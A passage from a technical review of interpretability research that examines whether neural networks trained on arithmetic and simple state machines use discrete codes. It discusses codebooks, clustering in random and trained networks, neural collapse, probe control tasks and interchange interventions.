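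Restricting the MLP blocks to a single code as well caused a large drop that barely showed in ordinary next-token accuracy, which fell from 46.36% to 45.27%. That accuracy could never be very high, because the machine picks each successor at random. A researcher who checked only next-token accuracy might have concluded that one code per block was nearly enough.

Performance recovered as *k* rose, but a larger *k* also makes the restriction much weaker. There are about 2¹¹⁰⁰ ways to choose 128 codes from 20,000. A 128-dimensional vector with 4 bits per number has only 2⁵¹² possible values, so the codebook in the last row could in principle carry more information than that vector. The result with 16 codes is better evidence that a network can compute through discrete codes, since 16 codes from 20,000 carry at most about 184 bits. Codebook size also varied between rows, so the table does not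 isolate the effect of *k*.

### Reading and swapping the codes

Tamkin and colleagues looked most closely at the network with one code per attention and MLP codebook because its codes are the easiest to read, even though it made the most mistakes. In the last three MLP blocks, some codes became active only on the second digit of a particular state, such as the 0 in state 40. Others marked a particular state together with the first digit of the next one. There are 686 such combinations in the machine and only 128 units in each MLP layer, so the network could not have given each combination its own unit.

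When a state's code was active, the network was in that state 97.1% of the time on average. The researchers also searched for the single unit that best identified each state, setting its threshold so that it detected the same share of the state's occurrences as the code did. When these units were above threshold, the network was in the matching state only 70.5% of the time. The codes are easier to interpret than single units, but a network can store a state as a pattern across many units, so a probe that reads all of them at once would have been a stronger baseline.

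The network used only a fraction of the codes available. It used 11 of the 10,000 codes in the first MLP codebook, roughly one for each digit. It used 1,027 and 943 codes in the next two codebooks and 247 in the last. In the later layers, several states often shared a code, and those states tended to have similar next-token probabilities. This resembles defining a state by its consequences, but the consequences were similar, not identical, so merging the states may be one reason the network made more invalid transitions.

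To test whether the codes affected the output, the researchers replaced the active code with the code for another state and let the network continue. They measured the difference between the resulting next-token probabilities and those the other state normally produces. Swapping the state codes in the MLP layers removed most of the difference, and swapping the codes that combine a state with a digit removed almost all of it. These results are averages over 500 random pairs of states. Swapping codes in a single MLP layer, or in all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect, so the network must store the state in several MLP layers at once.

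This is an interchange intervention, and it provides good evidence that these codes do what their labels suggest. However, the architecture guarantees part of what makes them a vocabulary. When different states select the same code, the codebook outputs only that code, so later layers cannot use the differences between the states. The network learned which inputs should share a code and what effect each code should have.

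### Did the original network already have these codes?

Tamkin and colleagues trained the weights along with the codes, so their method interprets "a new network rather than the original one", as they acknowledge. But they also report results with the original weights left unchanged, which bear more directly on whether ordinary networks have a vocabulary.

They compared four ways of training networks with codebooks on the attention heads, using the state machine and two language models, one trained on children's stories and one on Wikipedia articles. They measured valid transitions for the state machine and next-token accuracy for the language models.

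| Training method | State machine (4 layers) | Stories (1 layer) | Wikipedia (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network, weights and codes both adjusted | 96.39% | 57.91% | 46.16% |
| Random initial weights, weights and codes both adjusted | 52.35% | 55.67% | 38.53% |
| Trained network, only codes adjusted, to predict tokens | 58.48% | 47.08% | 31.22% |
| Trained network, only codes adjusted, to reconstruct activations | 43.44% | 51.73% | 28.35% |

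With the original state-machine network's weights fixed, fitting codes to its heads' outputs gave at most 58.48% valid transitions. If each head had already produced one of a few thousand messages, and variation in the form of each message had not affected later layers, the network's behaviour should have stayed almost unchanged, at close to 97%. The result therefore counts against the idea that the network was already using single codes. It could learn to work with them, but it apparently had to reorganize its computation to do so.

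This result is weaker evidence against discrete codes in general. A head might combine two or three symbols in one vector, as in the sums of fillers and roles that McCoy and colleagues describe, and a codebook that outputs one code at a time would miss the combination. The length of the vector might also matter, but a codebook based on angles discards it. Errors could build up across the network's 16 attention codebooks in four layers, because later layers receive inputs that did not occur in training.

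The optimization may also have failed. Codes trained to predict tokens should predict at least as well as codes trained only to reconstruct activations, since training could always arrive at the same codes. On the stories they did worse, at 47.08% against 51.73%, so training evidently missed better codes. On the state machine, training from random initial weights reached only 52.35%, although fine-tuning produced a good discrete solution. Tamkin and colleagues did not tune the settings thoroughly for each variant. A low score after fitting codes to a finished network therefore suggests, but does not establish, that the network lacked such codes.

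Using codes also reduced performance more on ordinary text. Without codebooks, the 24-layer model, which has 410 million parameters, predicted 50.52% of Wikipedia tokens correctly. With eight codes per head, it did about as well as a model with 160 million parameters and no codebooks. The researchers could still use the codes to partly control what the 24-layer model wrote. When they activated codes associated with football throughout a passage, the share of passages that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 95%.

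### Rounding between steps of arithmetic

Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, had small transformers solve lists of equations modulo 23. Some variables have given values, and others are sums, differences or products of earlier variables. Unlike adding two numbers, this task requires the transformers to reuse their own results, so errors can build up. For instance, if *a* = 20, *b* = 2 and *c* = 6, then *d* = *a* + *b* is 22, *e* = *b* + *c* is 8, and *d* × *e* is 176, or 15 modulo 23.

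The researchers trained on problems with up to 32 variables and tested on problems with up to 128. They counted a problem as solved only if every value was right, so a network that got each value right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only 88% of problems with 128 variables.

The network applies the same block of layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for problems with longer chains of dependent equations. At each repetition, it is trained to have the correct values of all variables it could have computed by then. In the discrete version, the network also converts its hidden state into symbols after each repetition. It picks the most likely entry from each of four lists, which contain token types, variable names, operations and values. It then looks up a vector for each entry, adds the four vectors, and starts the next repetition from the sum.

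A continuous version has the same repetitions and training targets, but passes its hidden state on without converting it to discrete symbols. Comparing the two versions comes close to isolating what the codes add. A transformer that wrote out its steps as text did well only up to about 40 variables. The continuous version did better on large problems, but its accuracy slowly declined as they grew, and the discrete version did significantly better. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the decline to noise, which accumulates in the continuous hidden states until they drift away from anything the network saw in training. Rounding to a symbol removes small errors before the next step can add to them.

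Lower sensitivity to noise is a plausible explanation, but the comparison does not rule out that the discrete network was also easier to train. With discrete states, the researchers could supply the correct symbols as input to each repetition during training, without waiting for the network to compute them. They could not do this with continuous states, which have no single correct version. The researchers also chose the best settings for each version by its average score across all the problem sizes, including the large ones, so the scores are probably somewhat too high for every method.

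Rounding does not correct errors large enough to select the wrong symbol. The researchers trained the network to detect and recompute such errors by randomly corrupting some values during training. This brought its accuracy on the larger problems close to 100% when the repeated block had four layers, but made no significant difference when it had two.

The researchers chose these codes themselves. They gave the network a list of the 23 possible values and, during training, the correct value for each variable. The experiment therefore supports the idea that discrete codes make long calculations more reliable, but it does not show that a network would develop them on its own.

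Training determined what the network computed between codes. Altabaa and colleagues examined a two-layer version without error correction that solved 99.98% of the test problems. It was the best of several that differed only in their random starting point. They focused on equations that add three variables. The first layer's attention heads copy the names of the three variables to the position of the answer, and the second layer's heads use those names to fetch the values. The MLP then adds the values modulo 23.

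The researchers argue that the MLP adds the three values with waves, much like the networks that add two numbers, although it could in principle treat the 23³ = 12,167 combinations as entries in a table. They ran every combination through the MLP and split its activations into waves in each of the three values. As the signal passed through the MLP, waves with the same frequency in all three values became dominant.

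This pattern is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any function that depends only on the sum has it, including a lookup table. The values' vectors before the MLP are stronger evidence, because their similarities follow a periodic pattern, as they would for points around circles. If the values were unrelated symbols, we wouldn't expect some pairs to be more similar than others. The network seems to start each repetition with symbols, add them as continuous quantities, and round the result back to a symbol.

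### Discrete wiring and continuous values

A network can also have discrete connections but pass continuous values along them. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such architecture, the Discrete Transformer. Its residual stream is a list of separate numbers, and each block appends its result to the list instead of adding it to the existing values. An attention head copies one number from one position. A small MLP selects two numbers from the list and computes a third from them.

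Each of these choices starts out as a blend of all the options. As training proceeds, a setting called the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1 and the blend narrows to a single option. The researchers can then describe the network as a short program. They test whether each attention head follows a simple rule, such as "copy the previous number", and search for a formula that reproduces each MLP. When the task was to add the last two numbers, the program simplified to *y* = *x*ₜ + *x*ₜ₋₁.

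The program for keeping a running total modulo 3 shows how little this has to do with a vocabulary. Let *s* be the previous total plus the new number, so that *s* is between 0 and 4. After combining its terms and rounding, the extracted formula is approximately

*y* = 0.15*s* − 0.66/(*s* + 0.59) − 0.56/(*s* − 2.53) + 0.90.

For *s* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, this formula gives 0.00, 1.00, 2.00, −0.03 and 0.98, which round to the correct remainders of 0, 1, 2, 0 and 1. But for *s* = 5, which never occurs in the task, it gives about 1.3 instead of 2. The formula is a curve that passes close to the five points used in the task, with a break between 2 and 3 that produces the wrap-around. It doesn't contain a list of remainders or a general rule for wrapping round.

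Zhang and colleagues compare the Discrete Transformer with MIPS, an earlier method for extracting programs from recurrent networks. As they describe it, MIPS fits an autoencoder to the trained network's hidden states to represent them as integers, then searches for formulas that connect the integers. On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 21 and the Discrete Transformer for 20. The difference was binary addition, where the Discrete Transformer's program reached 99% accuracy. Both failed at dividing binary numbers by 3. The comparison leaves out tasks whose rules the formula search could not express.

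MIPS is more relevant to whether ordinary networks have codes, because it fits the integers after training, without changing the network. Its results suggest that integers can capture enough of a recurrent network's state to recover a correct program for many simple tasks. However, a running parity needs only two states and a running total modulo 3 needs only three, so these tasks are about as favourable to integer codes as possible. The network may also compute its answers differently from the recovered program, even if that program is correct.

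The Discrete Transformer shows how architecture can determine the algorithm a network learns. To find the larger of the last two numbers, it normally computed *x*ₜ₋₁ + ReLU(*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁), which adds the difference only if the new number is larger. When the researchers removed the MLPs, an attention head found the larger number and copied it. Both methods are correct, and only the available components had changed. A program extracted from a restricted network is therefore a poor guide to what an unrestricted one would learn.

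### Codes in a chain of thought

Language models already have a discrete bottleneck when they write out intermediate steps before an answer (chain of thought), because each step has to become tokens before the model can read it again. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) argue that these tokens work like program variables, storing values for later steps to use. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on multiplying numbers and on finding the path with the largest total through a grid of numbers.

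The model struggled to multiply even two three-digit numbers without written steps, but was nearly perfect with them. Removing words such as "carry" and leaving only numbers and symbols did not reduce its accuracy, so the stored results seem to matter more than the surrounding language.

The researchers then replaced each single-digit multiplication with one special token. The token's vector has 20 entries, ten for the digit and ten for the carry. For 3 × 8 = 24, the entries for "digit 4" and "carry 2" are 1 and the rest are 0. Accuracy on multiplication stayed almost the same. The grid problems needed 50 entries to store larger numbers, and accuracy on four-by-five grids fell by 9%.

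Codes also have to come often enough that the layers between them can compute the next result to store. When the researchers merged neighbouring tokens in the grid problem, the model had to perform up to three compare-and-add steps between one token and the next, instead of one. It could still compute values with one or two digits, but its accuracy on larger values fell almost to zero.

To test whether later steps use the stored values, Zhu and colleagues changed a number in the written steps and let the model continue. When they changed a carry from 2 to 4 while the model was computing 8493 × 7, its answer changed from 59451 to 59471, as it should if the model had used the new carry. Such changes often had the expected effect, though less often for multiplication than for grids. The most common failure was a shortcut. When the researchers changed a carry in 7967 × 1000, for example, the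 next digit changed accordingly, but the model then wrote the usual product. It had apparently learned to copy a number when multiplying by 1, without using the steps it had just written.

These edits changed visible text, and the researchers did not make similar edits to the special tokens. The researchers also designed the digit and carry codes by hand and trained the model to produce them. The results show that a language model can calculate with stored symbols and may not use some of them even when they are visible. The results do not show whether the model's hidden states contain symbols while it computes the next token.

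Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, use learned codes instead of hand-designed ones. They turn written reasoning into images, compress the images into vectors, and sort the vectors into a codebook. They then add the codes to a large language model's list of tokens and train it to reason with them. This takes up to 20 times fewer tokens than written reasoning. They have a similar motivation to Altabaa and colleagues, which is that small errors in continuous reasoning steps can accumulate. But the codebook comes from compressed images of text, so its codes are not ones the language model had already developed.

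Arithmetic suits all these bottlenecks because the intermediate results it needs, such as digits, carries and remainders, have few possible values. Discrete codes can therefore be sufficient, and they probably help when a network has to reuse its results many times, but a network without a bottleneck doesn't have to use them.

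## Do clusters form without learned computation?

Hidden states can cluster in a network that has no built-in codes, even before training. In an untrained network, attention can pull vectors together, and random layers can preserve groups already present in the input. Training also produces clusters, but some may reflect only the required answer.

### How attention pulls vectors together

If an attention head gives the largest weights to the most similar vectors in a text, it moves each vector towards those already near it. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, studied this effect in a simplified transformer. They left out the MLP blocks and set attention's matrices to the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. They also kept every vector at length 1, much as the normalization steps in real transformers do, so all the vectors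 lie on a sphere. Treating depth as time *t*, they had each vector *x*ᵢ move according to

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *P*ᵢ[(1/*Z*ᵢ) Σⱼ exp(*β* *x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ) *x*ⱼ].

Here *Z*ᵢ makes the weights add up to 1, *P*ᵢ removes any movement that would take the vector off the sphere, and *β* sets how strongly attention favours similar vectors.

Geshkovski and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that, in three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement ends with all the vectors at a single point, whatever *β* is. In their simulations, the vectors often gathered into a few clusters first and stayed there for a long time. On a circle, for example, they settled into two clusters in a run with *β* = 4 and three with *β* = 9.

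These clusters last because sharply focused attention gives distant vectors almost no weight. Suppose 32 vectors start at right angles to one another. With *β* = 1, each vector places about 8% of its attention weight on itself. With *β* = 9, it places 99.6% on itself, and the formula implies that the vectors initially approach one another about 240 times more slowly.

Geshkovski and colleagues left open the problem of proving that the long-lived clusters form, and *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (2024) took it up. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) extended the clustering result to attention that looks only at earlier tokens, as in most language models. Rigollet's *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) describes the same two stages, in which several clusters form and eventually merge.

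However, the vectors in a random network don't always collapse to one point. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which every layer has a new random value matrix, which transforms the vectors that attention averages. The paper proves that in a very deep network without MLP blocks, the vectors for two tokens end up either at the same point or at opposite points on the sphere. In simulations, opposite groups also persisted with more than two tokens.

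These results all concern clustering among tokens in the same text, whereas studies of arithmetic usually compare hidden states at one position, such as the equals sign, across thousands of sums. Clustering of one kind does not imply the other. In the model with identity matrices, rotating all the starting vectors also rotates the point where they meet, so the meeting points for different inputs can lie anywhere on the sphere. Small arithmetic networks also have only a few layers, which gives tokens few steps in which to converge.

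In some deep networks, though, the weights could produce clusters across inputs as well. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) makes strong assumptions about the weights and finds that nearly every token vector keeps returning to a direction determined by the value matrix, or to its opposite. Hidden states pooled from many inputs to such a network might therefore form two clusters, even if the network had never learned a task with two categories.

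### Comparing trained and random language models

Informal experiments posted on an online forum in 2026 tested these ideas on two language models: GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, and ALBERT, which applies the same layer repeatedly. The experiments compared the trained models with versions that had random weights of the same overall size. The inputs included an encyclopedia article, part of the *Iliad* and some computer code.

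The token vectors collapsed together much sooner in the random models. By the fifth layer of the random GPT-2 Large, most pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means pointing in the same direction. The vectors in the trained model stayed much further apart. They collapsed almost completely in the random ALBERT, and also in a trained ALBERT run for many more layers than it was trained to use. The vectors in the random GPT-2 Large never collapsed completely, perhaps because each layer pulls them towards a different point.

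The method used to count clusters looks for dense groups, determines the number of groups itself, and can leave isolated points unassigned. Trained models typically had about 50 clusters per text. Random models had fewer clusters, which were larger and more tightly packed. In both versions of GPT-2 Large, roughly half the tokens belonged to a cluster.

The count of 50 needs some caution because the method accepted groups of as few as two tokens. Repeated words also start with the same token embedding, so some clusters may just be repetitions of one word. But the comparison still shows that training spread the vectors out in these models, so tight clusters are not a sign of learning.

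### Groups inherited from the input

Researchers saw similar effects in recurrent networks long before transformers. *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* reports a surprising amount of clustering in randomly generated networks. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that such clusters can be useful. When a network starts with small weights, its hidden state depends mostly on the latest input and progressively less on earlier ones. The states therefore group by recent inputs, which often suffice for a reasonable prediction.

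This matters for carries because the most recently read column of a sum usually determines the carry. Suppose an untrained recurrent network reads a long decimal sum from right to left, and its states form one cluster for each of the 100 digit pairs. If we labelled each cluster with its most common carry, the labels would be right about 95% of the time, even though the network has learned nothing about addition. The errors would all be in the ten pairs that sum to 9, where the labels would be right about half the time.

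Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild hidden states from a few active features, can also find readable features in random networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted them to Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three random versions:

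- the models' original weights, before any training
- new random weights throughout, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same new weights, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices left in place

As a control, they also ran the trained models on embeddings of pure noise, drawing a new random vector each time a token appeared. The features should then be impossible to interpret.

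To score a feature, a large language model wrote an explanation of it based on text that activated it, then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in other text were the ones that activate the feature. Scores for the noise control were close to chance. The random and trained transformers often had similar scores, and the autoencoders often rebuilt their hidden states with similar accuracy.

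Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features came to represent more abstract properties. In random models, features at every depth tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. Such features score well because they are easy to explain, but they mostly repeat what was in the input.

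Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why random networks have such features. Token embeddings may already be combinations of a few underlying features, and multiplying them by any matrix gives combinations of the same number of transformed features. Random layers may also make the data sparser. In experiments with artificial data and word vectors, sparse autoencoders often needed less activity to describe the output of a random MLP than its input. The researchers did not determine which effect matters more in the Pythia models.

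These results undermine the argument that if features are readable and reconstruct a network's states well, the network must have learned them. In an arithmetic network, a feature for "7 in the tens place" could come straight from the embeddings of the digit and its position. A feature for "this column produces a carry" is harder to explain this way, since it must respond to 45 digit pairs and ignore others that contain the same digits.

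Heap and colleagues point out that the results do not rule out sparse autoencoders finding more in trained models than in random ones. The results also have little bearing on intervention experiments, such as those in which swapping a carry changes only the expected digit, because a network with random weights throughout gives no reliable answers to change. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest Pythia models, and Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which interpretability scores did distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers. The problem may therefore be less severe in small arithmetic networks.

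### Random layers that can add

A random network is a useful control only if it does not perform the computation that researchers are looking for. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, found that a random network can sometimes perform it. They gave two-layer transformers random weights, froze the attention and MLP blocks, and trained only the token and position embeddings and the unembedding matrix.

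One task was addition modulo 199. The other was adding two ten-digit numbers, with the digits reversed so that the network could handle carries from right to left. The table shows median accuracy on test questions over ten runs. Width is the number of values in each hidden state.

| What was trained | Width | Modular addition | Ten-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,024 | 100% | 100% |
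| Embeddings and unembedding | 1,024 | 100% | 100% |
| Unembedding only | 1,024 | 0.4% | 27.3% |
| Everything | 16 | 97.2% | 67.5% |
| Embeddings and unembedding | 16 | 1.3% | 26.6% |

The frozen layers needed to be wide. Zhong and Andreas argue that a wide random network already performs many computations on different small sets of directions, and that training the embeddings places the inputs in directions where those computations are useful. The hidden states support this explanation. On modular addition, ten directions accounted for 64% of the variance after the first layer of the frozen network, compared with 22% in a fully trained network.

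The frozen network also seems to have learned something like the rotation algorithms described earlier. Its embeddings placed the numbers around circles, and its scores depended little on how far apart the two numbers were, as in the Clock algorithm. Zhong and Andreas therefore call the solution Clock-like. But changing the first number had effects 88% similar to changing the second, closer to the original Pizza network's 99% than to the Clock network's 33%. Whichever algorithm the solution resembles more, it shows that random attention and MLP weights can take part in a precise calculation.

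Finding the same clusters in a network with random weights is therefore an ambiguous result. If the embeddings are random too, the frozen network does not solve modular addition in a form that a simple readout can use. Training only the unembedding gave 48% accuracy on the training questions but 0.4% on the test questions, about the same as guessing. Clusters in such a network probably come from the inputs or the architecture.

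Similar clusters may have two other explanations if the embeddings are trained. In one version of their experiment, Heap and colleagues kept a trained model's embeddings and randomized everything else, so the network still contained learned structure. If the embeddings place numbers on a circle, random layers may preserve part of that circle. Zhong and Andreas instead trained the embeddings to work with the random layers, and the resulting network can add. Its clusters could be part of the computation, even though the layers that produce them are untrained.

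A flexible probe may also be able to recover a carry from an untrained network of width 1,024, because the network contains so many combinations of its inputs. This would show that the information was available, but the probe might be calculating the carry itself.

### Noise and discrete states

Training can also produce discrete states where there were none before. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, encouraged this by adding noise to small recurrent networks during training. The networks had 20 units, and each updated its state according to

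*h*ₜ = tanh(*W**x*ₜ + *U**h*ₜ₋₁ + *h*ₜ₋₁ ∘ *X* + *b*),

where *x*ₜ is the current input, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the previous state, *X* is a vector of random numbers, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. It is steep near zero and almost flat further out. If a unit's total input is 0 and noise shifts it by 1 in either direction, the output ranges from −0.76 to 0.76. If the total input is 4, the same noise changes the output only from 0.995 to 0.9999. Keeping a unit's output close to −1 or 1 therefore reduces the effect of noise. The researchers also penalized large weights, which switched off unnecessary units. They multiplied the noise by each unit's previous activity, so it had little effect on inactive units.

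The networks were trained on addition in bases 2 and 4, and on recognizing strings that follow simple rules, such as containing an even number of *a*'s. At each step of an addition task, the network read one pair of digits, moving from right to left, and wrote one digit of the answer. All the networks reached 100% accuracy on the training and validation data.

The base 4 network had six active units, whose values were always near −1 or 1, and its hidden states formed 14 compact clusters. Only one unit sent signals back to the recurrent layer, so it presumably held the carry, the only thing the network has to remember between columns. The state also has to determine the digit the network is about to write. Four digits and two carry values make eight combinations, so the network used more clusters than it needed.

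The clusters behaved like the states of a machine. From any state in a cluster, the same input led to the same next cluster. When the researchers added random errors to the states, the errors shrank almost to zero within a few steps. This partly answers Kolen's objection that small differences within a cluster can grow.

The researchers also ran networks on strings of a million symbols, about 10,000 times longer than the training strings. Accuracy stayed at 100% on two of the string-recognition tasks. The researchers did not report this test for addition.

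Oliva and Lago-Fernández chose conditions that favour discrete states. In a network trained without noise, a typical unit's output covered the whole range from −1 to 1. Their results therefore support the conclusion that a network may develop stable codes if noise would otherwise disrupt information it has to keep. Small transformers trained on arithmetic usually have no such noise in their activations.

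### The clustering hypothesis in recurrent networks

Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, tested whether hidden states cluster without added noise. They use "clustering hypothesis" for the idea that clusters of hidden states correspond to meaningful states. They trained 1,416 recurrent networks of four types on 59 tasks that a finite-state machine can perform, and analysed the 1,350 that reached at least 80% accuracy.

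For each hidden state, they knew the correct state of the smallest machine that performs the task. They measured each cluster's ambiguity, the entropy of the correct states within it, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Ambiguity is 0 if all the cluster's members correspond to the same correct state, and 1 if they are spread evenly over all the correct states.

A linear classifier given the correct labels could separate the states perfectly in 91% of the networks. K-means, which had no labels, did worse. With eight times as many clusters as correct states, it had no ambiguity in 58% of the networks. Ambiguity at this setting averaged only 0.018 but reached 0.67 in the worst case.

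The extra clusters may reflect how the networks store their states. When Muškardin and colleagues built a recurrent network by hand to imitate a given machine, each combination of a state and an input had its own cluster. A decimal adder built this way could have 200 clusters, one for each combination of two carry values and 100 digit pairs. It would then have far more clusters than the two carry values it needs to store, though a researcher could merge the clusters that lead to the same future outputs.

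Some of the best scores meant very little because many clusters contained only one or two hidden states and could hardly be ambiguous. Another method, mean shift, gave perfect results for 1,331 of the 1,350 networks at its finest setting, where it found as many as 1,500 clusters among about 2,500 states.

Changes during training provide better evidence that the networks learned their clusters. In the examples that Muškardin and colleagues followed, ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with correlations between −0.87 and −0.96 depending on the type of network. If the architecture alone had produced the matching clusters, they should have been just as good at the start of training.

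Even so, the researchers compared clusters with correct states but did not swap states to test whether a network treated members of the same cluster alike. The tasks also favour clustering, because each needs only a few states. When the team later tested context-free languages, which can require unlimited memory, the clusters matched the correct states much less closely.

### Neural collapse

Training a network to classify its inputs can also produce clusters through an effect called "neural collapse". Researchers first described it in image classifiers that continued training after they had fitted their training examples. In the last layer, hidden states for inputs with the same correct label move towards their average, and the averages for different labels spread out until they are equally far apart.

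A simplified calculation shows why states with the same label come together. Suppose the network can place the final hidden state *h* for each input wherever it likes, and training penalizes long vectors. If *w*_c is the output vector for answer *c* and *y* is the correct answer, the loss for one input is

−*h*·*w*_y + log Σ_c exp(*h*·*w*_c) + (*λ*/2)‖*h*‖².

The first two terms are the usual penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability, and *λ* sets the penalty on length. For fixed output vectors, this loss is bowl-shaped, with exactly one lowest point. Its position depends on the correct answer but not on the input, so all inputs with the same answer have the same ideal hidden state.

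Real networks cannot place each state independently, and weight decay penalizes the weights, not the hidden states, so the collapse may be incomplete. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) cites a paper by Súkeník and colleagues whose title calls neural collapse "globally optimal" in deep regularized transformers. Small arithmetic networks may not be deep enough for that result to apply.

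If a network for addition modulo 113 reached full neural collapse, its final hidden states would form 113 perfect clusters, one per answer and all equally far apart. Replacing each state with its cluster's average would leave every answer unchanged, whatever method the earlier layers had used. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the answer depends almost entirely on ten directions, and at most 11 points can be equally far apart in ten dimensions. The 113 answers therefore cannot be equally spaced in those directions, but states with the same answer could still cluster.

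Neural collapse could also explain Kruthoff's finding that the final MLP block made states more similar when they led to the same answer. Any network that has learned to give the right digit with high confidence should show this effect, whether or not it has a vocabulary.

Neural collapse is a poorer explanation for carry classes in earlier layers. If no carry comes in, a column containing 0 and 1 and a column containing 5 and 6 both have the answer digit 1, but only the second produces a carry. Training on that digit alone would push the two states together, whereas a code for the carry has to keep them apart. The exception is the first digit of the answer when a network adds two five-digit numbers and always writes six digits. That digit is 1 if the leftmost column produces a carry and 0 if it does not, so the output label is identical to the carry. Neural collapse alone would therefore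 produce two clean clusters at that position.

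## Which tests separate a learned vocabulary from clustered activations?

Carry clusters that later layers use can look the same in a plot as clusters that training on the answer digit would produce anyway. Researchers have to test what the rest of the network does with the hidden states to tell them apart. The main tests, from weakest to strongest, are checking a probe against random labels, replacing states with codes, swapping states between inputs, and repeating the replacements and swaps on unfamiliar inputs.

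### Probes and random labels

If a probe can read the carry class from hidden states, the states contain information about it, but a flexible probe may have learned to compute the class itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with random labels. For carries, a researcher would assign each of the 100 digit pairs a fixed random class and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels follow no rule, the probe has to memorize them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

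Hewitt and Liang tested probes that identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on random ones, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and left accuracy on the real labels almost unchanged. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but it was more selective on the second.

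*Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents this as the standard baseline for probes. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a variant that shuffles the labels between sequences, on tasks such as parity (tracking whether a count is odd or even). For parity, probes trained on the shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while those trained on the real labels reached at least 99.97%. But shuffled labels have no fixed relation to the input, so no probe could predict them for new sequences, however much it could memorize. This variant therefore doesn't measure a probe's capacity to memorize.

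Fixed random labels have a problem too, because the hidden states may contain the information a probe needs to predict them, as *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out. If a state identifies the word, or the digit pair, a probe can look up the label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) suggests measuring how compactly one can describe the labels given the hidden states, which penalizes complicated probes.

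High selectivity can also be misleading in arithmetic. Suppose the states hold the two digits separately and the network has not computed a carry. A linear probe could give each digit a weight equal to its value, add the two, and check whether the total exceeds 9. It would identify every carry class but fail on most random labels, because no such formula fits them. The probe would be highly selective even though it had done the addition itself. An untrained network that kept the digits separate would give the same result, so the random-weights control is also needed.

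### Replacing states with codes

In the sufficiency test, the network has to finish the sum using codes in place of its hidden states, so the test covers the later layers, which probes leave out.

A network with a real carry code could fail this test if the same state also holds the last digit of the column's sum, because replacing the whole state with the average for its carry class erases that digit. The researcher should replace only the part that encodes the carry class, such as the output of one attention head.

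A network could also pass because its later layers don't use the state. To rule this out, the researcher should insert the wrong code as well and check that the answer changes.

### Swapping carries between sums

An interchange intervention inserts real states from another sum instead of codes, so it can also test whether states with the same code are interchangeable.

Suppose the inserted part holds the carry class of the tens column, and the network is adding 342 + 215 = 557. The tens digits, 4 and 1, sum to 5, so this column doesn't carry. If the inserted state comes from a column containing 6 and 2, which sum to 8, the class is the same and the hundreds digit should stay 5. If it comes from a column containing 7 and 6, which sum to 13, the hundreds digit should become 6. Columns containing 5 and 5 or 9 and 9 should have the same effect as 7 and 6.

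The effect of a state from a column that sums to 9 should depend on the units, which produce a carry in 348 + 215 but not in 342 + 215.

| Class inserted for the tens column | Hundreds digit, 342 + 215 | Hundreds digit, 348 + 215 |
|---|---|---|
| Never carries | 5 | 5 |
| Sums to 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Always carries | 6 | 6 |

If the state recorded only whether the digits reached 10, at least one result in the middle row would be wrong. These swaps can therefore distinguish a three-valued class from the two-valued signal that Quirke, Neo and Barez's interventions suggest.

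There are 9,900 ways to replace the state for one digit pair with the state for another, few enough for a researcher to try them all. Of these swaps, 4,050 stay within a class and 5,850 cross between classes. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the proposed algorithm predicts. But when the units do not carry, exactly half of all swaps should leave the hundreds digit unchanged, so a network that ignored the inserted state would score 50%. Reporting swaps within and between classes separately avoids this problem.

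Swaps within a class matter most in ordinary networks, because codebooks like those of Tamkin and colleagues already remove any differences between states with the same code.

### Moving gradually from one carry to another

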